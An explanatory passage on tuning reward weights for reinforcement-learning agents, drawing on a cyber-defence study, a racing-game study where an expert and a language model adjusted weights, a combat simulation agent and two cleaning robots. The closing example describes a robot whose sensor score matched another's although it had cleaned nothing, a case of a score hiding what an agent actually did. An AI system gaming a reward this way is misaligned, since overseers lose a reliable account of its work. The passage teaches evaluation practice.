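*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) varies the balance between defending a network and keeping it available to ordinary users, changing the weights in steps of 0.1. Availability weights of up to 0.2 made little difference. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained considerable access while the attacker gained little, so testing only 0 and 0.2 would have missed the most useful range.

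In the three-plan example, trying whole-number weights from 1 to 5 shows that the switch lies between 2 and 4. A second round with smaller steps can show how close the designer's preferred weight is to the switch. The discount factor and any time penalty belong in the same test, since both move the switch.

A racing-game study shows how abruptly results can change when reward weights are adjusted. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had a human expert and a language model each adjust a racing agent's weights over several rounds. The expert's first weights produced a car that ran out of time in 94 percent of races. With the fifth set of weights, the car finished 93.6 percent of its laps. After one more adjustment, it finished only 26 percent and again ran out of time in half its races. The language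 model never matched the expert's best result, but its last weights produced a car that finished 80.4 percent of its laps. Afonso and colleagues don't report retraining on the expert's last weights, so an unlucky training run could partly explain the drop. Training several agents at each setting would separate the effect of the weights from chance.

Results should list casualties separately from the score. At a weight of 1, the assault scores 6 on average, and so would a plan that succeeds 60 percent of the time without losing anyone. A useful table gives the chance of success, the average loss, the average over the worst tenth of battles and the losses by type of unit. It should also be based on enough battles. The revised OpSim agent was reported with ten evaluation runs, which would have about a 35 percent chance of missing a disaster that happens in one battle out of ten.

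Finally, someone has to watch the recordings. Neither tuner in the racing study could do so, because both received only summary statistics, which can show that a car ran out of time but not whether it crawled, stopped or drove in circles. For a combat agent, the most informative recordings are probably those of the battles with the heaviest losses, the battles that ran out of time and the last few turns of any battle. Källström and Heintz (2019) note that a neural network's actions are hard to explain, which is a problem when an instructor debriefs pilots after an exercise.

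Osei reports a final sensor score of 23 for both cleaning robots, although the paper's other figures imply a one-point difference. Osei had to count the rugs and the deliveries to learn that one robot had cleaned nothing and the other had cleaned half the dirt.
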